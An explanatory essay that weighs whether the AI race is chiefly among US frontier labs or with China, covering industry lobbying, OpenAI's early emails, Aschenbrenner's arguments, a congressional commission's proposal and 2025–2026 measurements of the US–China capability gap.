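# Is the AI race really among US labs rather than with China?

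## The objection and its origins, 2017 to early 2023

American AI companies and US officials often argue that the United States must develop artificial intelligence quickly because the country is in a race with China. Objectors answer that the leading American companies are mainly racing one another, and that they talk about China because it helps them commercially. The dispute goes back to 2017 and is still unsettled. In November 2026, as Donald Trump and Xi Jinping prepared to meet in Shenzhen, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) questioned how real the race is.

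A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Objectors usually have OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta in mind. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The China race narrative is the claim that the US and China are racing to the most powerful AI and that the US must win. Labs need compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run models. The US government has tried to hold China back by restricting its compute, mainly through export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools. The US greatly widened these controls in October 2022.

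### Three separate claims

The objection usually arrives as a single thought, but it combines three claims:

- a factual claim, that the closest competitors at the frontier are American;
- a motive claim, that companies invoke China to get what they want commercially, such as lighter regulation or public money;
- a policy claim, that China therefore does not justify the speed at which the labs are moving.

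None of these entails the others. Suppose that OpenAI's nearest rival is Anthropic and that the best Chinese lab is a year behind both. An OpenAI executive could still sincerely fear China, because a rival in third place can catch up, and a government may care more about a foreign power in third place than about which domestic company is first. The factual claim therefore doesn't settle the question of motive. It doesn't settle policy either, because whether a year's lead gives the US room to slow down depends on how quickly Chinese labs are catching up, and on whether whoever builds AGI first gains a lasting advantage, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner would argue in 2024. A stronger factual claim, that US companies are racing to AGI and China is not, appears in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025). That claim doesn't follow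 from China being behind.

The motive claim invites the most common mistake, which is to conclude that an argument is false because the people making it profit from it. A company that builds flood walls profits from flood warnings, but its warnings can still be correct. Self-interest does make a warning weaker evidence. If an executive would warn about China whether or not China was close, the warning should hardly change anyone's estimate of how close China is, and the listener has to look for other evidence.

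The policy claim also doesn't depend on how close Chinese labs are to American ones. Someone might think they are level and still oppose racing, because they believe two hurried competitors are more dangerous than two careful ones. Someone else might think China is too far behind to catch up and still want speed for the sake of medicine or economic growth.

### From a Chinese plan to an American talking point

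In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI, which DigiChina published in English as *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and set three deadlines. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Its core AI industry was to be worth more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and a trillion in 2030. The State Council also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

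Americans were right to see rivalry in this plan, but its targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 do not include AGI. The targets concern research standing, the size of an industry, and the use of AI in factories, hospitals, cities, farming and defense. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 history of the narrative, dates American fears of losing to this moment. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon told readers of *The Atlantic*, in a sponsored article, that the contest might matter more than the space race.

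That same year, according to a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, Sam Altman of OpenAI began warning American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* (Landymore) reports that when officials asked for a source, Altman replied "I’ve heard things", and that an official who looked into the claim concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". The intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a program, as *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) also reported.

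If this account is accurate, it is strong, direct evidence for the motive claim, since Altman was asking for money and offered no source. But both retellings depend on one magazine's reporting years after the event, and an official's failure to find a secret program does not show that Altman knew there was none. The same investigation reports that in 2017 Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, suggested playing world powers, including China and Russia, against each other, perhaps in a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, described the scheme as a "prisoner’s dilemma" in which each country would find it dangerous not to pay. Landymore writes that the company dropped the idea after some employees threatened to quit. Brockman's apparent willingness to consider selling to China suggests that beating it was not his first concern.

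Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, brought the argument into public view when he testified to the Senate in April 2018. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on some 87 million users, and the official record of the U.S. Congress shows that senators pressed him about consent, advertising and Russian interference in elections. He raised China when Senator Orrin Hatch asked what sort of regulation would not help. According to VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook’s biggest problems*, Zuckerberg accepted that companies should obtain "special consent" for face recognition, but said American firms still had to be able to innovate, "or else we’re going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

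A year later the threat was antitrust action, as politicians and activists called for the government to break up Facebook. Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, told CNBC in May 2019 that a breakup would not address people's real concerns and could help Chinese rivals, as AFP (2019) reported. According to Business Insider's account of the interview, she said she had heard the worry about China in private meetings with both parties, along with the observation that Chinese companies "are not going to be broken up". Days later Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google, told *The Daily Telegraph* that "regulatory bias" in the US and Europe was holding back Western technology companies and benefiting China.

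Sandberg may well have been reporting accurately. Open Markets Institute's *Why Monopolies Abroad Don’t Justify Monopolies at Home* (2019), a rebuttal from an anti-monopoly group, quotes Senator Mark Warner making the same argument in April, a month before Sandberg did. Warner said that if the US were to "chop off the legs of Facebook and Google", Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent might take their place. The institute replied that this was a false choice. If the government forced Facebook to sell WhatsApp and Instagram, both services would still exist, under American owners or at least not automatically under Chinese ones, and Facebook would hold less data about its users. The institute added that the US enforced its anti-monopoly laws most aggressively between the mid-1930s and the early 1980s, a period when the country was not weak.

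Jon Bateman made a more careful case for caution in an article the Carnegie Endowment (2019) posted that October. American technology companies contribute directly to military and intelligence work, and their size can be an asset. When the Pentagon wanted a global cloud that would function in combat, only Amazon and Microsoft were eligible to bid. Unlike the executives, Bateman considered the risks of keeping the companies intact as well as the risks of breaking them up. The Pentagon's trouble finding bidders arguably illustrates both sets of risks.

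The narrative gained official standing through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and Schmidt chaired. Its 2021 report warned that the US was not sufficiently prepared and that "China’s plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The commissioners recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Much of this happened in some form. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In October 2022, the Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was among the officials behind them.

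### AI Now's analysis of April 2023

Critics had noticed the pattern early. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee, co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. In remarks that the institute reproduces on its site, she called the China argument "a really convenient narrative". She argued that it makes regulation, or even a pause to think about ethics, look like a way of losing. The institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) develops this criticism, arguing that a sporadic talking point had become an institutional position, which industry and national security figures used to resist regulation and win state support. It includes a timeline of statements and events, and follows the China argument through three areas of policy.

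The evidence on antitrust begins in 2018, when an Associated Press photographer took a picture of Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In September 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper attacking a set of antitrust bills on national security grounds. One bill would have made large platforms share data and work with outside services, which the association said could benefit foreign entities. Two others would have restricted mergers by American giants but not by their foreign rivals. Twelve former senior defense officials then signed a letter making similar arguments, and *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or otherwise linked to big technology companies.

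AI Now also reports contrary evidence. In his July 2021 order on competition, President Biden rejected the lobbyists' reasoning and said the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition, "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization." Meanwhile, Beijing was tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent. It did not break them up, so Sandberg's prediction remained literally true, but the enforcement undermined the claim that the Chinese government leaves its leading companies unrestrained.

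On data privacy, critics complain that companies describe China as having no rules and then ask for fewer rules at home. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that a proposed federal privacy law could hinder American firms in "a global race with China to lead the world in AI". AI Now responds that China had been developing its own data protection law while the US still had no general federal statute, and that Chinese consumers had also objected to face recognition. It concedes that passing laws does not guarantee enforcement. It is less fair to Zuckerberg, presenting his 2018 answer as an attack on consent requirements. In the fuller quotation, he accepts special consent but warns against going further.

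AI Now thinks the narrative achieved most in industrial policy, meaning public support for chosen industries. The security commission had a reply on this point, since its reasons were not simply the industry's. The commissioners described the consolidation of the AI industry as itself a "threat" to American competitiveness. They argued that a few Silicon Valley firms were drawing researchers away from startups and government, that the cost of compute was limiting how startups could grow, and that commercial priorities were setting the direction of the technology. On this reasoning, competition with China is a reason for the state to build what the market will not, but not a reason to leave Facebook alone. Zuckerberg and the commission, which Schmidt chaired, both argued from rivalry with China but reached quite different conclusions about Big Tech.

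AI Now responds that the concern about consolidation was not carried into policy. Its example is the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers across the country shared data and compute. The planners cited the commission and spoke of "democratizing AI", but they relied on public-private partnerships, and AI Now expected the government to end up renting the machines from the same few cloud companies. AI Now also drew on the record of the commission's successor, the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt and the commission's other leader founded in October 2021 and which went on to favor "non-regulatory approaches to governance".

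Companies used the China argument repeatedly, and the industry funded some voices that looked independent. It is also suspicious that companies gave the same answer to different questions, such as whether splitting off Instagram would weaken American AI and whether a privacy law would. None of this establishes that they were insincere. Zuckerberg's notes show that he prepared the argument, but executives also prepare lines they believe. A timeline of statements that invoke China can't show how often companies could have used the argument but didn't. Warner and Bateman also reached related views, and neither was running a technology company.

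The objection at this stage was about motive and policy. AI Now offered nothing on the factual claim in 2023. It didn't estimate how far Chinese models trailed American ones, and most of the companies in its evidence appeared as owners of platforms, shops and app stores rather than as labs competing to build AGI.

### Too strategically important to fail

The AI Now Institute returned to the subject two years later, after the labs had become central to it, arguing in *AI's False Gods* (2025) that the race positions AI companies as "not just too big, but too strategically important, to fail". The phrase extends an idea from banking, where a government rescues a very large bank because its collapse would hurt everyone at home. If officials also believe that a company's decline would help a rival power, they have a second reason to support it and a reason to hesitate before disciplining it, even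 while it is healthy.

AI Now calls this stage "AI arms race 2.0" and traces it to the Biden years. Companies had earlier cited China mainly to block regulation, but now they could also cite it to obtain investment, subsidies and help with infrastructure. OpenAI argued that a broad right to train on copyrighted work was a security imperative. Google was preparing to tell a court that splitting up the company would harm national security, an argument similar to one in Zuckerberg's 2018 notes. Lobbying of this kind grew sharply from 2024. AI Now also blames warnings of AI catastrophe, which it says make the technology look all-powerful and so strengthen the case for keeping it from China. Transformer, another objector, instead treats the same dangers as a reason for Washington and Beijing to cooperate.

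Export controls allow a test that the 2023 evidence did not, because here fear of China costs some American companies money. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost access to a large part of its market and has called the controls "misguided". AI Now describes both Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle as "deeply unhappy". Anthropic, which needs chips but does not sell them, wants the controls tightened. The controls also hamper its Chinese competitors. In these cases, companies' positions on China follow their revenue fairly closely, which supports the claim about motive. But the government imposed the controls even though some of the country's most valuable companies objected, which is hard to explain if the narrative about China only serves industry.

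## The dispute over whether China was racing at all, 2023 and 2024

### Google as the first rival

Executives prepare public statements for an audience, so they are poor evidence of motive. OpenAI's founders also left private emails, many of which came out through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and these show that the rival they worried about was Google. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that almost nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He also asked whether Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran, should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", according to *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of the emails.

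Google had owned DeepMind, a London AI lab, since 2014. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was planning large counteroffers to his new staff, and the next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Musk had insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding rather than $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

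By 2017 the contest was about hardware. That July, Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, had about 100,000 of the chips used to train models. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. In January 2018 Musk told his colleagues that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". That December, after leaving the board, he estimated that OpenAI had a zero percent chance of staying relevant without drastic change. OpenAI (2024) published these messages to rebut Musk's claims in court.

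In July 2017, Musk forwarded a news article about Beijing's national AI plan. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, adding that this was maybe another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely and outlined a path in which OpenAI would stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company in 2018, and turn into a "Government project" at some unknown date. The timing suggests that fear of China was not what made OpenAI commercial. Eight days earlier, Brockman had noted Musk's view that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure, and OpenAI attributes the change to the billions of dollars it needed for compute. Musk was also worried that China would steal OpenAI's work, not that a Chinese lab would reach AGI first.

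The emails support the objectors' factual claim for 2015 to 2018, at least for OpenAI. They are less damning about motive. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief, could create "an AGI dictatorship". That fear is about power as well as market share, and I doubt anyone could cleanly separate the two concerns in people who were also negotiating over their own equity.

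The emails cannot show whom OpenAI feared in 2023, and the company chose which ones to publish. In its 2024 commentary on them, OpenAI wrote, "It is critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI," though this had no obvious bearing on whether Musk had once wanted a for-profit OpenAI. The same passage told Musk, who by then owned the competing lab xAI, to fight in the marketplace rather than the courtroom.

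After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had to catch up. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and merged Brain with DeepMind that April. Competition from ChatGPT is enough to explain both steps.

### The case that there was no race

AI Now had asked what companies gained by talking about a race. In mid-2023 a contributor to an online forum about AI risk instead assumed the companies were sincere, but denied on three grounds that the US and China were in a race to AGI at all.

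First, China did not have the chips. Training with more compute was the most reliable way to get a stronger language model, and Chinese companies had been unable to buy the best chips since October 2022. They could design advanced chips but could not build the machines that make them, and in early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan joined the US in restricting sales of those machines. Beijing had been trying to create a leading chip industry since the 1990s, but two state projects from that decade had left only one company, which made chips to a mid-2000s standard and held around 3% of the world market for contract manufacturing. The contributor conceded in a footnote, however, that Nvidia was still selling China the H800, a chip with deliberately slower connections to other chips, and that the controls were therefore not yet having much effect. The argument about chips was a prediction that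 the next generation of models would be too large for China to train.

The second ground was censorship. No developer could guarantee that a language model would never mention the Tiananmen Square massacre, and draft Chinese rules of April 2023 prohibited AI-generated content that subverted state power. Chinese companies would therefore either keep their models weak or release a strong one, cause a scandal and have to shut it down. Baidu's Ernie Bot seemed to support this prediction. Baidu introduced it in March 2023 with pre-recorded clips, and people who tried it rated it slightly below GPT-3, which was nearly three years old. On this view, the Communist Party wanted narrow, controllable AI for surveillance and censorship, and did not want large language models because they were too unpredictable.

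Finally, the contributor expected the government to move money away from chips because it had more urgent problems. An aging population, rising labor costs, and problems with food security and public health all threatened the Party's hold on power more than coming second in AGI did.

The argument implied that companies had no grounds to fear a Chinese AGI, and that any company speeding up because of that fear should stop. This version of the objection is harder to dismiss because it doesn't involve accusing anyone of bad faith. A company that sincerely cites China has to answer it with facts about China.

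One reader pointed out that China had built 162 of the world's 500 largest supercomputers and could compensate for lower-quality chips with quantity. Another replied that most of these machines predated the export controls. A further reply noted that one of the ten fastest ran on Chinese-made chips. Timing was also a problem, because controls that would only hurt China in ten years would do little to reassure someone who expects AGI in five.

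The more damaging reply was that China didn't act as if it lacked interest. Chinese researchers were working extensively on large language models, and MiniMax, a startup working on products like ChatGPT, was about to raise more than $250 million. The censorship argument was also hard to reconcile with a fear of runaway AI, since there is much less reason for that fear if governments reliably notice and block misbehaving systems. I think the censorship argument was the weakest of the three grounds even in 2023, because censorship gives a company a reason to filter its model's answers as well as to keep the model weak. The strong Chinese models released in 2025 support this view.

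One of these critics agreed that the US would easily win a race under the conditions at the time, but thought China would carry on if the US stopped. This is a good argument against stopping but a much weaker one against slowing down, since a country that would win easily has some time to spare.

"The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", published in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023, made a narrower case. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and relied on foreign research, so the US could regulate AI without losing its lead. Toner was then on OpenAI's board, so the article can't be dismissed as the view of an outsider hostile to the labs. Its argument is also more robust than the forum post's, which depends mainly on the Party being uninterested in AGI. The article's conclusion requires that China be behind and likely to stay there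 for a while. If Beijing became interested in AGI, the conclusion would then depend on how quickly China could catch up.

### Aschenbrenner's reply

Leopold Aschenbrenner took up that question on June 4, 2024, in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He became the best-known of the race proponents, who say that competition with China is real and should shape how fast the US develops AI. He had worked at OpenAI on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI much smarter than its supervisors. His whole argument assumes that AGI could arrive around 2027. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questioned the assumptions behind that forecast.

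Aschenbrenner's case begins with military power. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, to act as billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China in *Situational Awareness*, uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead can matter. The US-led coalition had roughly the same numbers as the Iraqi army but weapons 20 to 30 years ahead. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive. In his view, nuclear weapons would not protect the loser, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could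 build thousands of interceptors. He thinks even a lead of months might be enough if AI begins to automate AI research.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a short lead in AI becoming a long lead in weapons. That happens only if automated researchers speed up military technology enormously and testing and manufacturing can keep pace. He admits that unknown frictions could slow this process, but thinks a decisive advantage requires no miraculous inventions. He also accepts that the US could fall behind in one or two ordinary technologies, such as stealth or hypersonic missiles, and still be safe. His disagreement with objectors is therefore partly about whether AI is that kind of technology. If it is, the US can tolerate China being in third place, but if AI is what he describes, the US has to know that China will stay there.

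He conceded most of the objectors' points about where China stood in 2024. He wrote that the best Chinese models were no better than those of second-tier American labs, that some were close copies of American open releases, and that China had produced none of the recent key breakthroughs. He also thought the Party probably had not yet grasped the importance of AGI. But he claimed that it eventually would, and that China could then catch up by outbuilding the US and stealing its algorithms.

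The Chinese chipmaker SMIC could already produce 7-nanometer chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100. Aschenbrenner estimated that Huawei's version gave two to three times less performance for the money, which he considered affordable because making the chip accounts for only a small part of a data center's cost. He called the number of such chips China could produce a critical open question. But he expected electricity to matter more than chips. The largest future training clusters might need 100 gigawatts, and in the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the US has in total.

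Theft mattered more to Aschenbrenner. He thought better algorithms might give American labs the same advantage as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but that the labs were barely protecting them. Thousands of people had access to the important secrets, many of which could be explained in an hour's conversation. The *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness* predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. In the worst case, China would steal a finished model capable of doing AI research and use it to catch up at once, even from far behind. Some critics replied that stolen methods are useless without practical know-how. Aschenbrenner answered that Chinese labs had already shown they could run large training jobs, so they would need only the methods.

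Aschenbrenner used Google as his example of how fast a laggard can recover. It had looked far behind when ChatGPT came out, and a year and a half later it was putting up "a very serious fight". The comparison is a fair warning against complacency, but Google already had DeepMind, enormous amounts of compute and many of the world's best researchers. China was starting from further back in 2024. By his own account, American companies had bet far more on scaling than Chinese ones had, and Western labs had much of the key talent.

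Aschenbrenner also thought a large lead was the best hope for safety. With a two-year lead, the US could pause for six months at a critical moment or devote much of its compute to making its systems trustworthy, but it would rush if its lead were only two months. He considered a treaty with China "fanciful" while the race was close, because either side could secretly break out and gain a decisive advantage within months. Once the US was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs if China accepted safety rules. Under this plan, China would have to wait quietly while the US acquired what Aschenbrenner said would be complete dominance. He acknowledged the danger, warning that the incentives to strike first would be tremendous.

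### Would a government project end the rivalry between labs?

A national lead helps safety only if the companies that hold it agree to use it to slow down. If OpenAI pauses for six months and Google does not, OpenAI merely loses its place. Aschenbrenner makes a similar point in "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He writes that competition could push all the labs to "simply race through the intelligence explosion", his term for the period when AI rapidly improves AI, and that they would have to coordinate to slow down.

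He finds the same problem in security, which he calls a "tragedy of the commons". If strict precautions slow a lab's research by 10%, no lab wants to adopt them alone, because its competitors will overtake it. Yet the country would be much better off if every lab adopted them, since an American lead that grows at 90% of full speed is worth more than one China can copy immediately.

This is close to what the objectors say. Aschenbrenner thinks the threat from China is real and that rivalry among American companies is making it worse. If theft is China's main route to AGI, a lab that moves faster without better security mainly gives China more to steal, so his argument gives little support to a lab that cites China to avoid restrictions.

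His solution was a national project, which he expected to be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing more than outright nationalization. He wanted the project partly to end commercial rivalry, but more to keep out Chinese spies and to avoid leaving the most powerful weapon in the world in the hands of "random CEOs". Once the danger had passed, companies would go back to developing civilian uses on their own. The rivalry between nations would continue, and a merged American project might well intensify it.

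Aschenbrenner presents all this mainly as a prediction, and some readers objected to that. *Against Aschenbrenner* calls the essay "performative", meaning that describing AI as a matter of national survival helps to create the dangerous world it describes. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* finds his premises about AI progress and its military importance believable, but disputes that a government takeover must follow. Events so far favor the second criticism. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a commentary on his forecasts, reports that by May 2026 the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and Washington had loosened its export controls. His deadline for the project had not yet passed, however. The commentary also finds that his predictions about technology and electricity did much better.

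Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. By September 2024 he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his biography for an event at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). Such a fund benefits when investors believe AGI is near, which is a reason to discount his confidence about when it will arrive. It is less of a reason to discount what he says about China, because the strict security and government control he recommends would probably reduce private profits, and because the fund has no bearing on how many 7-nanometer chips SMIC can make. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes the fund as a hedge, a way to make money before the government steps in.

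### The commission's "Manhattan Project"

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its leading recommendation. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which studies how the government might run such a program more safely, quotes this wording. Altman had compared a plan to beat Google to the Manhattan Project in 2015, and he reportedly made the same comparison in 2017 about a program he attributed to China.

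The journalist Garrison Lovely read the commission's report on the day it came out, looking for evidence that China was racing to build AGI, as one of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters. In 793 pages and 344 endnotes, he found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the US build it. The report described China's wish to lead in AI and to withstand American pressure, which is a different ambition from building AGI. Lovely noted that the market size China's 2017 plan set as a target for 2030 was not far above ordinary forecasts, which suggests normal industrial growth rather than a plan to transform the world. He argued that the commission had given no reason to think China was racing, though he did not claim to know that it wasn't.

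Lovely also found mistakes by the commissioners, who referred to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3", described OpenAI as a model, and defined AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing the best human minds at every task. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, though it turned out to have four while the US had dozens.

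One reader welcomed Lovely's criticism but thought it flawed. He objected that Lovely had complained about missing evidence while offering little of his own, and that a plan from 2017 was almost no evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, after nearly everyone had changed their minds about AI. The reader agreed with what he took to be the common view, that China had not been racing so far, but suspected that it was deciding whether to start, partly in response to how hostile the US appeared. If so, a public American call for a race could prompt China to join one.

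Lovely replied that the commission had every reason to find evidence of a Chinese AGI program, and that its failure to produce any was itself fairly convincing. His other criticisms weaken this argument because they suggest that the commission didn't look hard. The more careless the report was, the less we can infer about China from its lack of evidence.

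## Strong Chinese models and the restated objection, January 2025 to August 2026

On January 20, 2025, Donald Trump returned to office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI had released its first such model four months earlier. The forecasters of 2023 had predicted that Chinese companies would either lack the chips for a strong language model or be too afraid of the censors to release one. DeepSeek made R1 an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that "the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke an order that hampered American companies, Transformer reports.

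R1 ended the claim that China could not compete. Over the next eighteen months, estimates of how far China trailed the US ranged from a couple of weeks to most of a year.

### Measuring the capability gap

The capability gap is the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. Comparing test scores alone can mislead. For example, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Stanford figures in which the difference between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in 13 months, but two percent may be trivial on one test and take a year to close on another. Most analysts therefore count the months between the release of a Chinese model and that of the American model that performed about as well. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. Before the summer of 2026, it found that every model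 at the frontier since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

The most detailed measurement comes from CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI assumes that each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each question *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance of a correct answer is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities that best fit the results, giving the five fields equal weight. It reports them on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.

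V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives it about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the gap at about eight months. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On one mathematics contest V4 Pro got 97% and GPT-5.5 got 100%, but a test on which every leading model is near the maximum can't show much of a gap. The gap was wider on two tests that are not public. V4 Pro got 46% and GPT-5.5 got 79% on abstract puzzles, and they got 44% and 78% on rewriting programs in another language. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, whereas DeepSeek could pick which results to publish, so eight months is the better estimate. CAISI is not neutral, though, since part of its job is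 to help keep the US ahead.

In CAISI's results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, nearer to DeepSeek's model than to OpenAI's. But OpenAI's closest rival in the comparison was still American, and Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. A week earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", as quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model this strong until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the US lead was gone.

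The gap had not quite closed. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) counted 19 on which K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 12 on which it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, estimated that the gap was three to five months, down from six to nine. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was at least four months and probably six, because K3 did better on benchmarks than in practical use. By contrast, the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*, cited an American think-tank report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

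Official testers examined only K3's hacking ability. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, which the best American models managed about 20 times. But K3 outperformed the strongest earlier open-weight model, and it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

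The better measurements put the gap in 2026 at between three and eight months. It is smallest on the benchmarks that developers choose to publish and largest on private tests and long tasks.

### Competing without racing to AGI

These results undermine the claim that China cannot compete. They count much less against the version of the objection that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, set out in May 2025 in "The Most Dangerous Fiction". He accepts that Chinese firms compete, but denies that China is in a race to AGI and to lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his line that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke write that American companies are running the AGI race against each other and using "the spectre of Chinese AGI" as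 their justification.

Ó hÉigeartaigh does not dismiss the fear behind the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes him as saying it is plausible that AI will at some point allow whoever leads to keep that lead indefinitely. He argues that the Chinese state is not trying to gain such a lead first. He and three co-authors have also traced how the technology industry used the China race narrative to pursue military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. Transformer's history draws on that work and acknowledges that some of the people promoting the narrative sincerely believe it.

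The evidence about Beijing's aims mostly supports him. China's AI+ plan, its most comprehensive AI strategy, deals with spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the wording is cautious, and the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. The government has also made no concerted move to gather the country's compute in one place, which a serious state program would need, and this is stronger evidence than either document.

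The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, however, have all said that they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive calls it the company's primary objective. Objectors can't dismiss this by pointing to government plans, because in the US, too, companies started the race. The best answer comes from Scott Alexander's late 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He notes that American technology giants can pay for enormous data centers themselves, but DeepSeek is far poorer, so the state would need to lead a Chinese build-out on that scale. If so, a founder's ambitions matter less in China than in the US.

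American companies have more to spend. Transformer points out that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison is uneven, since Alibaba is much richer than Zhipu, but Alexander also sees no Chinese equivalent to the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies like Google and Microsoft are spending on data centers.

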